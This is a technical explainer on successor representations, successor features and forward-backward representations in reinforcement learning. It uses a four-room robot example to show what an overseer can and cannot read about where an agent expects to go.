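# Successor representations as a way to see what reinforcement learners anticipate

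## What a successor representation predicts

A successor representation is a table of predictions about where an agent will go. Each row is for a state the agent could be in now, and gives the average number of future visits the agent will make to every state, with later visits counting for less. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the idea to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Neuroscientists have since adopted it, and Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, describe it as a prominent account of how to forecast long-run outcomes from experience.

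The table should interest anyone who oversees an artificial agent. Reinforcement learners usually work with a value, a single number for how much reward lies ahead. From a value of 8.1, an overseer can learn how well things should go by the agent's own measure, but not which places the agent will pass through, because quite different futures can have the same value. A successor representation separates the predicted future from the scoring of that future, so an overseer could in principle inspect the prediction on its own.

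### States, policies and values

For example, a robot might be in a building with four rooms: Start, Vase room, Corridor and Goal. One door leads from Start to the Vase room, which contains a fragile vase, and another leads to the Corridor. Both rooms open onto Goal, so either route takes two steps. Once the robot reaches Goal, it stays there.

Each room is a state, meaning a complete description of the agent's situation at one time step. (For a real robot the state would also have to include such things as whether the vase is still whole.) Going through a particular door is an action. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions in each state, written π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s. The environment contributes the probability P(s′|s,a) of arriving in s′ after taking action a in s. Reinforcement learning theory normally assumes that these probabilities depend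 only on the present state and action and not on the earlier history, which is the Markov property. Averaging the environment's probabilities over the policy's choices produces a transition matrix:

T(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′|s, a)

Each entry of T is the probability that the agent, following its policy, will be in s′ one step after being in s.

Reward is a number R(s) attached to each state. Suppose the robot's designer assigns a reward of 1 for every step at Goal and 0 for every step elsewhere. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts by giving anything t steps ahead a weight of γ^t. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2025) shows the effect with a short line of states that has a reward of 1 at one end. With γ = 0, only a move that reaches the reward immediately has any value. With γ = 1, every move has the same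 value because the agent can always reach the reward eventually, so the values don't help it choose. With γ = 0.9, the agent has a reason to take the shortest path.

The value function V is the expected discounted sum of rewards from a state onward:

V(s) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t) | s₀ = s ], summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Q(s, a) is the same sum when the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. An agent with accurate Q-values can act by picking the action with the highest one. The robot reaches Goal at step 2, so with γ = 0.9 it collects 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 and so on, which adds up to 8.1. The total is the same whether it takes the door to the Vase room or the door to the Corridor, and the vase doesn't affect it.

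### The definition and its matrix form

The successor representation, written M, replaces reward with a count of visits:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γ^t 1(s_t = s′) | s₀ = s ]

The symbol 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Counting starts at t = 0, so the agent's current state contributes a full visit. The agent's occupancy of a state is the discounted time it spends there, and M is a table of expected occupancies. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman use this form in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*. An entry rises when a visit is more likely, comes sooner or lasts longer, and the entry alone does not show which of these is the reason.

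There is a closed formula for M. The expected value of a 0-or-1 count is just the probability that it equals 1, and the probability of being in s′ exactly t steps after s is the corresponding entry of T multiplied by itself t times. So

M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). The series converges because no entry of any power of T exceeds 1 while the weights γ^t shrink geometrically. Multiplying the series by γT yields the same series without its first term. Subtracting one from the other leaves M − γTM = I, and hence

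M = (I − γT)^(−1)

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) gives both versions, using the series to compute a single row and matrix inversion to compute all the rows at once. The intermediate step can be rearranged as M = I + γTM, which means that the visits ahead of an agent are the one it is making now plus γ times the visits ahead from wherever it goes next. Algorithms that learn M from experience use this relation.

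Value follows directly. Every visit to s′ at time t adds γ^t R(s′) to the discounted reward. Grouping those contributions by place instead of by time gives

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summing over s′

or V = Mr, with r the list of rewards. Stachenfeld and colleagues credit this decomposition to Dayan. M holds all the information about where the agent goes, and r holds all the information about what each place is worth.

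Every row of M has the same total. The agent is always in some state, so each row of each power of T sums to 1, and each row of M sums to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 the total is 10. Multiplying a row by 1 − γ therefore turns it into a probability distribution over states. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) explains this normalised occupancy as the result of averaging out time with a geometric distribution. If a run ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, including the present one, the normalised row gives the probability that the agent is in each state when the run ends.

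The literature also uses a second convention. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a review that spans AI and neuroscience, starts counting at the next step, so its matrix is T(I − γT)^(−1). Multiplying that matrix by γ and adding I gives (I − γT)^(−1). Murphy's overview evaluates policies with (I − γT)^(−1) but switches to next-step counting when it introduces the successor representation.

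### The four rooms worked through

Let the robot's policy be to go by the Vase room. From Start it moves to the Vase room with certainty, from there to Goal, and at Goal it remains. If someone were to put it in the Corridor, it would go to Goal from there too. With γ = 0.9 the whole matrix is:

| From | Start | Vase room | Corridor | Goal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 10 |
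| Vase room | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Corridor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The row for Start contains 1 for the present step, 0.9 for the single visit to the Vase room one step later, 0 for the Corridor, and 0.81/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1 for staying at Goal forever from step 2. With a reward of 1 per step at Goal, the value of Start is again 8.1. Dividing the row by its sum, 10, gives 10%, 9%, 0% and 81%.

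If the robot goes by the Corridor instead, the row for Start changes to 1, 0, 0.9, 8.1, and the value of Start is still 8.1. An overseer cannot tell the two policies apart from the value, but can see from the row which one takes the robot past the vase. A robot that picks a door by tossing a fair coin has the row 1, 0.45, 0.45, 8.1. These entries are averages over runs, and each run visits only one of the two rooms, once.

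Separating M from r also makes some what-if questions easy to answer. If the designer adds a penalty of 1 for each step in the Vase room, the value of the vase route becomes 8.1 − 0.9 = 7.2, and M doesn't change. But the future can't be inferred from a value alone. A reward of 0.81 in every room would also give Start a value of 8.1 under any policy, because every row of M sums to 10.

The matrix can also be read by column. The column for the Vase room is 0.9, 1, 0, 0, and its nonzero entries mark the rooms from which this policy leads past the vase. This may be the more natural reading for someone concerned about the vase rather than the robot.

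The discount factor changes the row for Start even when the robot's path stays the same. At γ = 0.99 the row is 1, 0.99, 0, 98.01, and the Vase room's share of the total falls from 9% to just under 1%. At γ = 0.5 the row is 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, and the Vase room's entry equals Goal's. A short visit that does lasting damage can look negligible beside a long stay somewhere harmless, so the raw entry is often better to watch than the percentage.

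### One policy in one environment

T depends on both the agent's choices and the layout of the building, so M does too. The same building therefore has different successor representations for agents that behave differently. Carvalho and colleagues show this in a maze by comparing an agent that moves at random with one that takes the best path to a goal. From the same starting square, the expected occupancy of one state on that path is about four times as high under the best policy as under the random one. For another state, off the path, it drops to zero under the best policy.

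A zero in M therefore means only that the policy never visits that state. The Corridor is one step from Start, but its entry under the vase policy is 0 because that policy never goes there. Reading the row as a list of the states the robot can reach would be a mistake, and a serious one for safety. The same limit applies when rewards change. Suppose the Corridor now earns a reward and Goal earns nothing. The old M correctly gives the vase policy a value of 0 from Start, but it does not contain the better plan of going to the Corridor. Once the agent changes its policy to pursue the new reward, M has to change as well. Carvalho and colleagues treat values computed from the old matrix as a good first guess that will typically still improve on what the agent had.

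Changes to the environment do more damage. Suppose someone locks the door between the Vase room and Goal, and the robot keeps to its policy. It walks into the Vase room, pushes at the door and stays there. The true row for Start is now 1, 9, 0, 0, and the value of Start is 0. Locking the door altered only one transition, which doesn't involve Start, but it changed most of Start's row.

### Between stored values and simulated futures

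Textbooks commonly divide reinforcement learning algorithms into model-free and model-based. A model-free agent stores values, or a policy, that it has learned directly from experience. Choosing an action then takes little computation, because the agent only looks up what it has stored. But if the reward moves, the agent must relearn every stored value that depended on it. A model-based agent learns the one-step transitions and the rewards and uses them to work out the consequences of its actions, for instance by simulating possible futures. Given enough time, it can answer almost any question about what might happen, but as Carvalho and colleagues note, the number of runs needed to estimate values by brute simulation grows exponentially with the length of the runs.

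The successor representation falls between model-free and model-based methods. The agent stores long-run predictions, as a model-free agent does, but it predicts states rather than reward. To choose, it multiplies a stored row by the current rewards and adds up the results, without simulation. Vértes and Sahani (2019), in *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments*, call it a "precompiled" form of the model under a given policy, which describes both its advantage and its limitation well. The agent can adapt at once to a change in reward, at least in how it scores its present policy. It cannot adapt at once to a locked door, because the table doesn't store the individual transition that the lock affects. The successor representation also takes more memory than a value function. Russek and colleagues point out that the number of entries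 in M is the square of the number of states. The four rooms need 16 entries, where a value function needs 4, and a problem with ten thousand states needs a hundred million.

Whether to call an agent that uses a successor representation model-based or model-free is partly a matter of taste. The usual test is whether the algorithm predicts future states when making decisions, but *The successor representation, gamma-models, and infinite-horizon prediction* (Janner, 2021) argues that this distinction is less clear-cut than it seems. Russek and colleagues make a similar point about learning the successor matrix M by model-free methods. The procedure resembles model-free value learning, yet it gives the agent a kind of long-run model of transitions. For an overseer, the label matters less than what the agent stores. A row of M shows which states the agent expects to visit, information that is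 lost when the future is reduced to a single value.

Dayan's own concern in 1993 was generalisation, or how an agent should apply what it learns about one state to similar states. Dayan proposed that states are similar to the extent that their successors are similar, and that an agent's internal representation of states should reflect this. For example, the rows for the Vase room and the Corridor differ in their own entries but both have a 9 at Goal, so an agent that discovers a reward at Goal from one room should expect it from the other. Physical closeness is a poorer guide because, as Vértes and Sahani observe, two spots on either side of a wall can have very different values. Dayan showed that an agent could learn such representations with temporal difference methods, which adjust each prediction towards the one that follows it, and demonstrated the result on a navigation task.

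*The Successor Representation and Temporal Context* (Gershman, Moore and colleagues, 2012) identifies M as essentially the fundamental matrix from the older theory of Markov chains, which are processes whose next state depends only on the present one. Dayan's version looked closer to the fundamental matrix than today's does. According to a reader's online notes on *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, the original matrix was (I − Q)^(−1), where Q is the transition matrix of a chain that ends in absorbing states, and it had no discount factor. If reaching Goal ended the robot's run, the matrix's row for Start would be 1, 1, 0, which counts the visits to each of the three remaining rooms.

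### Actual occupancy, an observer's estimate and the agent's prediction

An agent's "successor representation" can mean three different things, which are easily confused. It can be the average occupancy that the agent's policy and environment will actually produce, an observer's estimate of that occupancy, or a prediction the agent itself may hold, right or wrong, of where it will go.

When T is the true transition matrix, the successor matrix M = (I − γT)^(−1) gives the agent's actual occupancy. This matrix exists for every policy, including those of agents that predict nothing. A robot with a fixed instruction to take the left-hand door and then keep walking has the same M as a robot that has learned to foresee its arrival at Goal. Being able to compute a successor matrix for an agent is therefore no evidence that the agent has foresight.

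An overseer can estimate the successor representation from recorded behaviour, without access to the agent's internals, by weighting each visit to a state by γ^t and averaging the totals across runs. With few runs, the estimate can be far off by chance. If the robot tosses its fair coin at Start and goes by the Vase room in 7 of 10 recorded runs, the estimated entry for the Vase room is 0.63, while the true one is 0.45. Short recordings also bias the estimate. An overseer who stops watching after 20 steps will put the occupancy of Goal at about 6.9 instead of 8.1. The estimate also describes the policy the agent had during the recording, which may not be the policy it has now.

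An agent's internal prediction can differ from what will happen. Russek and colleagues showed this in a simulation modelled on the psychologist Edward Tolman's detour experiments with rats. Their agent first learned M for a maze and then learned to seek a reward in it. They then blocked the path and repeatedly placed the agent in the square beside the barrier, so that it discovered the barrier only from there. The agent corrected the row for that square but not the rows for squares further back, because this kind of learner revises a state's row only after setting out from that state. Back at its starting point, the agent would have headed for the barrier instead of taking the detour.

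The locked door has the same effect on the robot. If we place the robot in the Vase room a few dozen times, its row for that room will approach the true values of 0, 10, 0, 0, but its row for Start will still be 1, 0.9, 0, 8.1. At Start, the robot will predict a long stay at Goal, but its policy will leave it locked in the Vase room.

An agent that knows the building perfectly can also predict wrongly if it is unsure where it is. Vértes and Sahani study agents that must infer their state from noisy observations. In their scheme, the agent averages the rows for the states it might be in, weighting each row by how probable that state seems. If a robot with a bad camera assigns equal probability to being in the Vase room and the Corridor, it predicts 0, 0.5, 0.5, 9. If it is in the Vase room, the true row is 0, 1, 0, 9.

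Because of these gaps, an overseer needs different evidence for different questions. Whether the vase is in danger depends on actual occupancy, which good records of behaviour may be enough to estimate, but whether the robot anticipated being near the vase depends on its own prediction. If somebody locks the door, an observer who then watches the robot from Start will soon have the occupancies right. But if the observer treated those figures as the robot's expectations on its first trip, they would wrongly conclude that it foresaw the trap.

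## Learning successor predictions and choosing actions with them

An agent that doesn't know T, and so can't use the formula M = (I − γT)^(−1), can learn M from experience with temporal-difference methods. These methods rely on the relation M = I + γTM.

### Learning the table one step at a time

Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′. It takes the row it has stored for s′, multiplies it by γ and adds 1 to the entry for s, because it was in s a moment ago. The result is the target for the row of s. The target is still partly a guess, but it includes one step of real experience that the old row lacked. The agent then moves the old row part of the way towards the target:

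M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + η [1(s) + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

The dot stands for the whole row, and 1(s) is a row with 1 at s and 0 elsewhere. The learning rate η, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the row moves. Carvalho and colleagues put the 1 at s′ instead of s because they count from the next step.

We can use the robot with the vase route again, with γ = 0.9, η = 0.5 and a table that is initially all zeros. On each run the robot goes from Start to the Vase room, then to Goal, where it stays for one more step before someone carries it back to Start.

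At the start of the first run, every row is all zeros. The target for Start is therefore 1, 0, 0, 0, and its row becomes 0.5, 0, 0, 0. The rows for the Vase room and Goal likewise gain 0.5 in their own entries. On the second run, the target for Start is 1, 0.45, 0, 0, where the 0.45 is 0.9 times the Vase room's 0.5, and the row moves halfway to it, to 0.75, 0.225, 0, 0. Start's entry for Goal is still 0 because the Vase room's entry for Goal was 0 when the robot left Start. On the next move, the target for the Vase room is 0, 1, 0, 0.45, and its row becomes 0, 0.75, 0, 0.225. Start's target first includes Goal on the third run, when the target is 1, 0.675, 0, 0.2025 and the row becomes 0.875, 0.45, 0, 0.101.

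The entry for Goal in each row develops like this:

| Row | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 50 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 7.33 | 8.1 |
| Vase room | 0 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 8.23 | 9 |
| Goal | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.43 | 9.23 | 10 |

The prediction of Goal spreads backwards by one room per run. If Goal were a hundred doors away, Start's row would have a zero for Goal throughout the first hundred runs. A zero in a learned table can therefore mean that the agent never goes there, or that the prediction hasn't reached that row yet. The row total helps to distinguish the two. A true row sums to 10, and Start's row after the third run sums to about 1.43, so most of the expected future visits are still missing from it. The Corridor's row stays at zero because the robot never sets out from there.

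Replacing 1(s) with R(s) and the row with a single number turns the rule into ordinary temporal-difference learning of values. At each step, a successor learner computes a prediction error for every state instead of the single error a value learner computes. Multiplying those errors by the states' rewards and adding them up gives the value learner's error, so the successor learner has the same information broken down by state.

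### From states to features

To choose between actions, the agent needs a row for each state-action pair. The row M(s, a, ·) holds the expected visits to each state when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Multiplying these visits by the states' rewards and summing gives Q(s, a).

A table like this is hopeless for an agent that sees the world through a camera, where practically every image is a new state. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed predicting features of future states instead of the states themselves. A feature is a number that describes some aspect of a state, and φ(s) is the list of them. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, suggest thinking of features as "salient events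 that may be desirable or undesirable to the agent". Both works attach features to transitions, but attaching them to states keeps the example simple. The successor features are then

ψ(s, a) = E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

Suppose the reward is linear in the features, meaning that R(s) = φ(s)·w for some list of reward weights w. Every term in the discounted sum of rewards then has the form γ^t φ(s_t)·w. Since w is the same in all of them, it can come outside the sum, which leaves

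Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

The robot could use just two features, one that is 1 in the Vase room and another that is 1 at Goal. From Start, the door to the Vase room has ψ = (0.9, 8.1) and the door to the Corridor has ψ = (0, 8.1). With w = (0, 1), both doors are worth 8.1. If the designer penalises visits to the Vase room by setting w = (−1, 1), the value of its door drops to 7.2 and the robot prefers the Corridor.

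The agent can learn ψ by the same rule as M, with φ(s) in place of 1(s). Learning w is easier still, since it only requires fitting observed rewards to observed features. As *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) notes, the successor representation is the special case in which each state has its own feature, equal to 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Fewer features are often enough for computing values. Barreto and colleagues observe that if only a few transitions carry reward, the agent gains nothing from having more features than rewarded transitions. An overseer, however, may well care about states where the reward is zero.

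### Choosing among stored policies

An agent can use new weights w to re-evaluate an old policy, but that policy may suit the new task badly. Barreto and colleagues introduced generalised policy improvement to address this problem. The agent keeps the successor features ψ of several policies, perhaps one for each task it has already learned. In each state of a new task, it computes Q = ψ·w with the new w for every stored policy and available action, then takes the action with the highest value under any of the policies.

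Suppose the robot can also stand still, and has stored two policies: the vase route, and one that never moves at all. With w = (−1, 1), its options at Start are:

| Policy after the first action | First action | Vase room | Goal | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase route | Vase room door | 0.9 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| Vase route | Corridor door | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Vase route | Stand still | 0.81 | 7.29 | 6.48 |
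| Never move | Vase room door | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| Never move | Corridor door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never move | Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes the Corridor door and ends up with 8.1. The two stored policies would have earned 7.2 and 0.

The guarantee is that the combined policy does at least as well as the best stored policy, from every state and for every first action. If the agent's estimates of Q are off by at most ε, the combined policy π still satisfies

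Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

The last term can be large. With γ = 0.99 it is 200ε, so errors of 0.05 in the estimates allow a loss of up to 10. A second theorem compares the resulting policy with the best possible one for the new task. If each stored policy is optimal for some earlier task, the loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the sum of ε and a term proportional to the distance between the new weights and the nearest old ones. An agent should therefore do well on a task that resembles one it has already solved.

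But the first guarantee only sets a minimum. Suppose a robot has stored only the policy of never moving, and there is now a reward at Goal, two moves from Start. The robot can only consider one move followed by standing still, so it gives all three actions at Start a value of 0. These values don't favor leaving Start, although a value of 8.1 is available.

The agent's predictions can also mislead anyone who reads them. The winning ψ describes what would happen if the agent took one action and then followed a stored policy, but the agent chooses again at every step. Suppose the robot that knows only how to stand still gets a third feature for the Corridor, and a task that gives a reward of 0.1 per step in the Corridor and 1 per step at Goal. At Start, it chooses the Corridor door, with a predicted occupancy of 9 in the Corridor and 0 at Goal. An overseer would conclude that the robot intends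 to stay in the Corridor. Once it is there, however, the door to Goal is worth 9.1 and standing still is worth 1, so it leaves at once. Barreto and colleagues note that the maximum over the stored values is in general not the value function of any particular policy. Likewise, the predictions behind that maximum are in general not those of any particular policy.

In one test of the method, an agent moved through a simulated space of four rooms, collecting objects of three classes on its way to a goal. The rewards for the classes changed every 20,000 steps, through 250 tasks. Agents using successor features earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning. In a second test, a simulated arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions and improved on the other 8 as well. Only the reward changed in both tests. If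 the environment itself changes, for example when a door is locked, new reward weights can't correct the stored ψ.

### Learning the features from images

In these experiments the designers mostly knew which features mattered. An agent that receives only pixels has to learn φ as well. Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*, built an early system that did so. One part of their neural network turns an image into features, and a second part predicts the successor features for each action. They trained the system with three losses, that is, three measures of error for training to reduce:

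- The successor loss is the squared gap between ψ(s, a) and its temporal-difference target, φ(s) + γψ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action with the highest value in s′.
- The reward loss is the squared gap between the actual reward and φ(s)·w.
- The reconstruction loss is the squared gap between the original image and a copy that a decoder network rebuilds from φ(s).

Training alternates between shaping the features with the reward and reconstruction losses and, with the features fixed, training the predictions with the successor loss. The system performed about as well as a deep Q-network, the standard value-learning system of the time, in a grid maze and in a four-room map in the game *Doom*. When Kulkarni and colleagues raised the reward at the maze's goal from 1 to 3, updating w alone was enough to adjust the value at the far end of the maze. This was a mild test because the goal stayed in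 place and the agent didn't need a new route. The approach is still in use a decade later. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes a method that has the same reward and reconstruction losses and also trains the features separately from the successor features.

The separation is there because the successor loss has a useless solution when it alone shapes the features. If φ is 1 and ψ is 10 in every state, then with γ = 0.9 the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the loss is zero. The prediction is correct, since the discounted sum of a constant 1 is 10, but it makes every state look the same. Researchers call this representation collapse. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) proves that any constants with φ = (1 − γ)ψ bring the loss to zero. It also reports the collapse in a two-room maze, where the successor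 features of different states became nearly parallel.

Their remedy is to drop the successor loss. The agent fits w so that φ·w predicts the reward, and it trains ψ and the features so that ψ·w satisfies the usual temporal-difference rule for Q-values. Constant features no longer give zero loss, because rewards and values differ between states. The reward loss updates only w. If it also updated the features, it could push them towards zero where rewards are rare, because the resulting prediction of zero reward would be correct nearly all the time.

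Chua and colleagues compared this agent with a deep Q-network and several other successor-feature methods in grid mazes, a 3D four-room environment and simulated running robots. The tasks changed partway through, and in the main experiments the agents lost their stored experience at each change. The agent generally matched or beat the others. In a version of the four rooms with slippery floors, where the environment randomly replaced at least 30% of the agent's actions in two of the rooms, it was the only successor-feature method that still learned the second task well. But in one fully visible maze, with stored experience kept, an agent trained to make the features of different states less alike did slightly better.

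Dropping the reconstruction loss has a drawback for an overseer. In the four-room building, if only Goal carries a reward, the Vase room and the Corridor have the same reward and the same value, so the two remaining losses don't require the network to give them different features. The reconstruction loss would, because the rooms look different, but in these experiments it tended to interfere with learning the task.

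Chua and colleagues argue that their training amounts to the original successor loss projected onto w. Training therefore corrects ψ only in the direction that affects the current Q-value. With w = (0, 1), the robot's entry for the Vase room could be 0.9 or 500 without changing the loss.

Their measurements fit this. They calculated the true successor representation for two grid mazes and correlated it with what the agent had learned. After training, the average rank correlation was between 0.32 and 0.34. Before training, it was about 0.25 when the agent saw only part of the maze and 0.11 when it saw all of it. Chua and colleagues regard this as good agreement, but it is weak for someone who wants to read off where the agent will go. A separate decoder network recovered the true successor representation from the learned features with fairly low error, so the features contain much of the information.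 But they had to train the decoder on the true representation, which an overseer of a more complicated agent wouldn't have.

Frasco, Jarvis and Nangue Tasse (2026), in *Learning World Value Functions with Successor Representation and Vision Models*, keep one uncompressed successor matrix for the whole environment and describe each goal by a separate map of where the rewards are. A vision module predicts these maps from images. A reward map is simpler to learn than a value function because it doesn't have to encode how to reach anything. In 2D navigation, the system matched the performance of an oracle, whereas both classical and deep reinforcement learning baselines failed when the rewards changed. The matrix is also easier for a person to interpret, since its entries still refer to places. But one can list the places in 2D navigation, and most of the difficulty with successor features comes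 from settings where one can't.

### Outcomes that have no feature

A successor-feature agent has a great advantage for an overseer because it uses its predictions directly to choose actions. It ranks actions by ψ·w, so the overseer doesn't have to rely on a separate explanation that might have little to do with the choice. If the robot has w = (−1, 1) and someone changes the Vase room entry for the vase door from 0.9 to 2, the value of that door drops from 7.2 to 6.1. The weights also show which predictions the agent uses, since an entry with a weight of zero doesn't affect the ranking.

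All this holds only for outcomes that have a feature. If the robot's single feature is being at Goal, then ψ is 8.1 for both doors, and the vase appears nowhere in the agent's predictions, even when the robot is about to drive past it. The designer can't fix this by changing w, because w has no entry for the vase. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents that take on new rewards without further training, calls this dependence "the curse of φ". The features determine which aspects of the environment the agent preserves, and so which rewards it can represent accurately. The survey includes a test on a grid of 104 squares, with features that each covered a block of squares. With large blocks, the agent couldn't represent a reward that differed between squares in the same block, and this error disappeared only once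 the blocks were small enough.

Barreto and colleagues showed in 2018 that a performance guarantee still holds when the features can't express the reward exactly. The bound on the loss gains a term for the largest gap between the true reward and the closest reward the features can express, so performance should degrade gradually. However, the guarantee doesn't help an overseer find the outcome that the features omit. The same work proposed using the rewards of earlier tasks as the features, which removes the need to design any. Each entry of ψ is then an ordinary Q-value for one of those tasks, so a reader can see how much reward to expect on that task but not where the agent will go.

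Other researchers are trying to avoid choosing features separately. Di Ventura and colleagues describe TD-JEPA, a 2026 method that learns the features and predictions together with a single temporal-difference loss. Successor measures avoid features by predicting the occupancy of regions directly. Learned features needn't correspond to anything a person would name. With hand-picked features, the reader knows what each number means, but someone has to think of the vase before training. If they think of it afterwards, they must add the feature and let the agent learn its successor prediction, either from recorded experience that shows when the robot was near the vase or from new runs.

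## Forward-backward representations and the reward implied by a policy

A successor measure gives the discounted time an agent will spend in any region, and an overseer can pick the region after training, so the measure doesn't need a feature for the vase. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) showed how to learn successor measures for a family of policies at once. Its forward-backward (FB) representation also lets an overseer work back from a policy's label to a reward that the policy maximises.

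### The successor measure

A real robot almost never returns to exactly the same point, but it still makes sense to count its visits to a region X, such as the floor within a metre of the vase. The successor measure is

M^π(s, a, X) = Σ γ^t Pr(s_t ∈ X | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, π)

It obeys the same kind of recursion as M, known as a Bellman equation:

M^π(s, a, X) = 1(s ∈ X) + γ E[M^π(s₁, a₁, X)]

Here s₁ is the next state and a₁ is the action the policy takes there.

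A neural network can't store a number for every possible region, so it learns a density instead. Let ρ be the distribution of states in the training data. The density at s′ is the agent's expected occupancy of s′ divided by the share of the data that s′ makes up. If the data covers the four rooms equally, each room's share is 1/4, and the vase route's occupancy of 8.1 at Goal becomes a density of 32.4. An FB representation approximates the density by the inner product of two vectors with d entries each:

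density of future visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′)

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes F as summarizing expected future trajectories and B as summarizing the possible routes to a state. The task vector z, which also has d entries, labels the policy. Touati and Ollivier let B depend on the action as well, but B(s′) is enough when rewards depend only on the state.

### Training first, reward later

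Training uses no rewards. The agent explores, for example by picking a random z and following its policy for a while, and stores the transitions it sees. Each training step then draws a stored transition from s to s₁ under action a, an unrelated state s′ from the same data, and a random z. The policy labelled z takes the action with the highest F·z, and training makes this choice slightly random. F and B are adjusted to reduce the average of

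[F(s, a, z)·B(s′) − γ F̄(s₁, a₁, z)·B̄(s′)]² − 2 F(s, a, z)·B(s)

where the bars mark copies of F and B that change only slowly. The squared term pulls the prediction made at s towards γ times the prediction made one step later, as in other temporal-difference methods. The last term accounts for the visit the agent is making to s now. Checking directly whether s equals s′ wouldn't work, since two points drawn separately from a continuous space practically never coincide. An additional loss fixes the scale of B, because doubling F and halving B would otherwise make no difference.

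Once someone specifies a reward r, the agent computes

z = average of r(s)B(s) over states drawn from ρ

To reach a single state g, the agent can use z = B(g). To avoid certain states on the way, it subtracts a multiple of B(s′) from z for each such state s′. It then chooses the action that maximises F(s, a, z)·z, with no further learning or planning. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning.

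A policy's Q-value is the sum over states of its occupancy times the reward. In terms of the density, this is the average over the data of F(s, a, z)·B(s′) r(s′). F doesn't depend on s′, so it comes outside the average, leaving F(s, a, z)·z. The policy labelled z therefore picks the best action according to its own Q-values, and a policy that does so in every state is optimal.

### What a finite dimension loses

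Touati and Ollivier prove that a perfectly trained agent acts optimally for every bounded reward. In a finite environment, an exact F and B exist if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. If rewards depend only on the state, d only has to match the number of states, which is 4 in the four rooms. A continuous environment would need infinitely many entries. If F·B differs from the true density by at most ε on average over the data, for every starting state and action, the policy's value is below optimal by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, an average error of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 3, out of a highest possible value of 10.

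With a finite d, the agent can only represent rewards in the span of B, meaning rewards of the form B(s)·w for some list of weights w. Touati and Ollivier show that if F is the best possible for a given B, the policy is optimal for the reward in the span closest to r, measured by the average squared difference over the data. As a result, they write, "Any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0."

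Suppose B has three entries, one for Start, one for Goal, and one that is 1 in both the Vase room and the Corridor. If the designer gives a reward of 1 at Goal and −1 in the Vase room, then z = (0, 0.25, −0.25). The third entry would be the same if the penalty were in the Corridor instead. The robot values both doors at 7.65, halfway between the true values of 7.2 and 8.1, and may well drive past the vase.

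Small dimensions mostly lose local detail. In a grid maze with d = 25, Touati and Ollivier found that the agent often stopped right next to its goal, while heatmaps of its values were much sharper with d = 75. Sometimes the designer limits B on purpose. For the video game *Ms. Pacman*, Touati and Ollivier gave B only the player's position on the screen. This makes learning easier and still allows any reward that depends only on that position, but it rules out rewards that depend on where the monsters are.

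### Reading out where the agent expects to go

The simplest way for an overseer to use an FB agent is to compute F(s, a, z)·B(s′) for many states s′ from the training data. Setting the results to zero for states outside a chosen region, then averaging over the whole data set, gives the expected occupancy of that region. For the vase route and an exact representation, the density in the Vase room is 3.6 and the room makes up a quarter of the data, so the occupancy is 0.9, as before.

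The density can mislead if read on its own. If the Vase room made up only 1% of the data, the same occupancy would give a density of 90, and the room might look like the robot's main destination. As a check on the predictions, the average of F·B over all the data should equal 1/(1 − γ).

With the three-entry B, the best F predicts an occupancy of 0.45 in both the Vase room and the Corridor, whichever door the robot takes. A robot that chose its door by tossing a coin would have the same row, so an overseer couldn't tell from this readout that the robot was certain to pass the vase. The readout also assumes that z stays the same. To make an FB robot follow a recorded movement, people typically give it a new z at every step. F·B then predicts what would happen if the robot kept pursuing the current z, even though z will change at the next step.

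### Reading out the implied reward

Now suppose that the overseer knows z but not the reward behind it. Many rewards give the same z, but one of them has the form r̂(s) = B(s)·w. The average of r̂(s)B(s) is Cw, where C is the average of B(s)B(s)ᵀ over the data, a d-by-d matrix. Setting Cw equal to z gives w = C^(−1)z, provided that C has an inverse, and therefore

r̂(s) = B(s)·C^(−1)z

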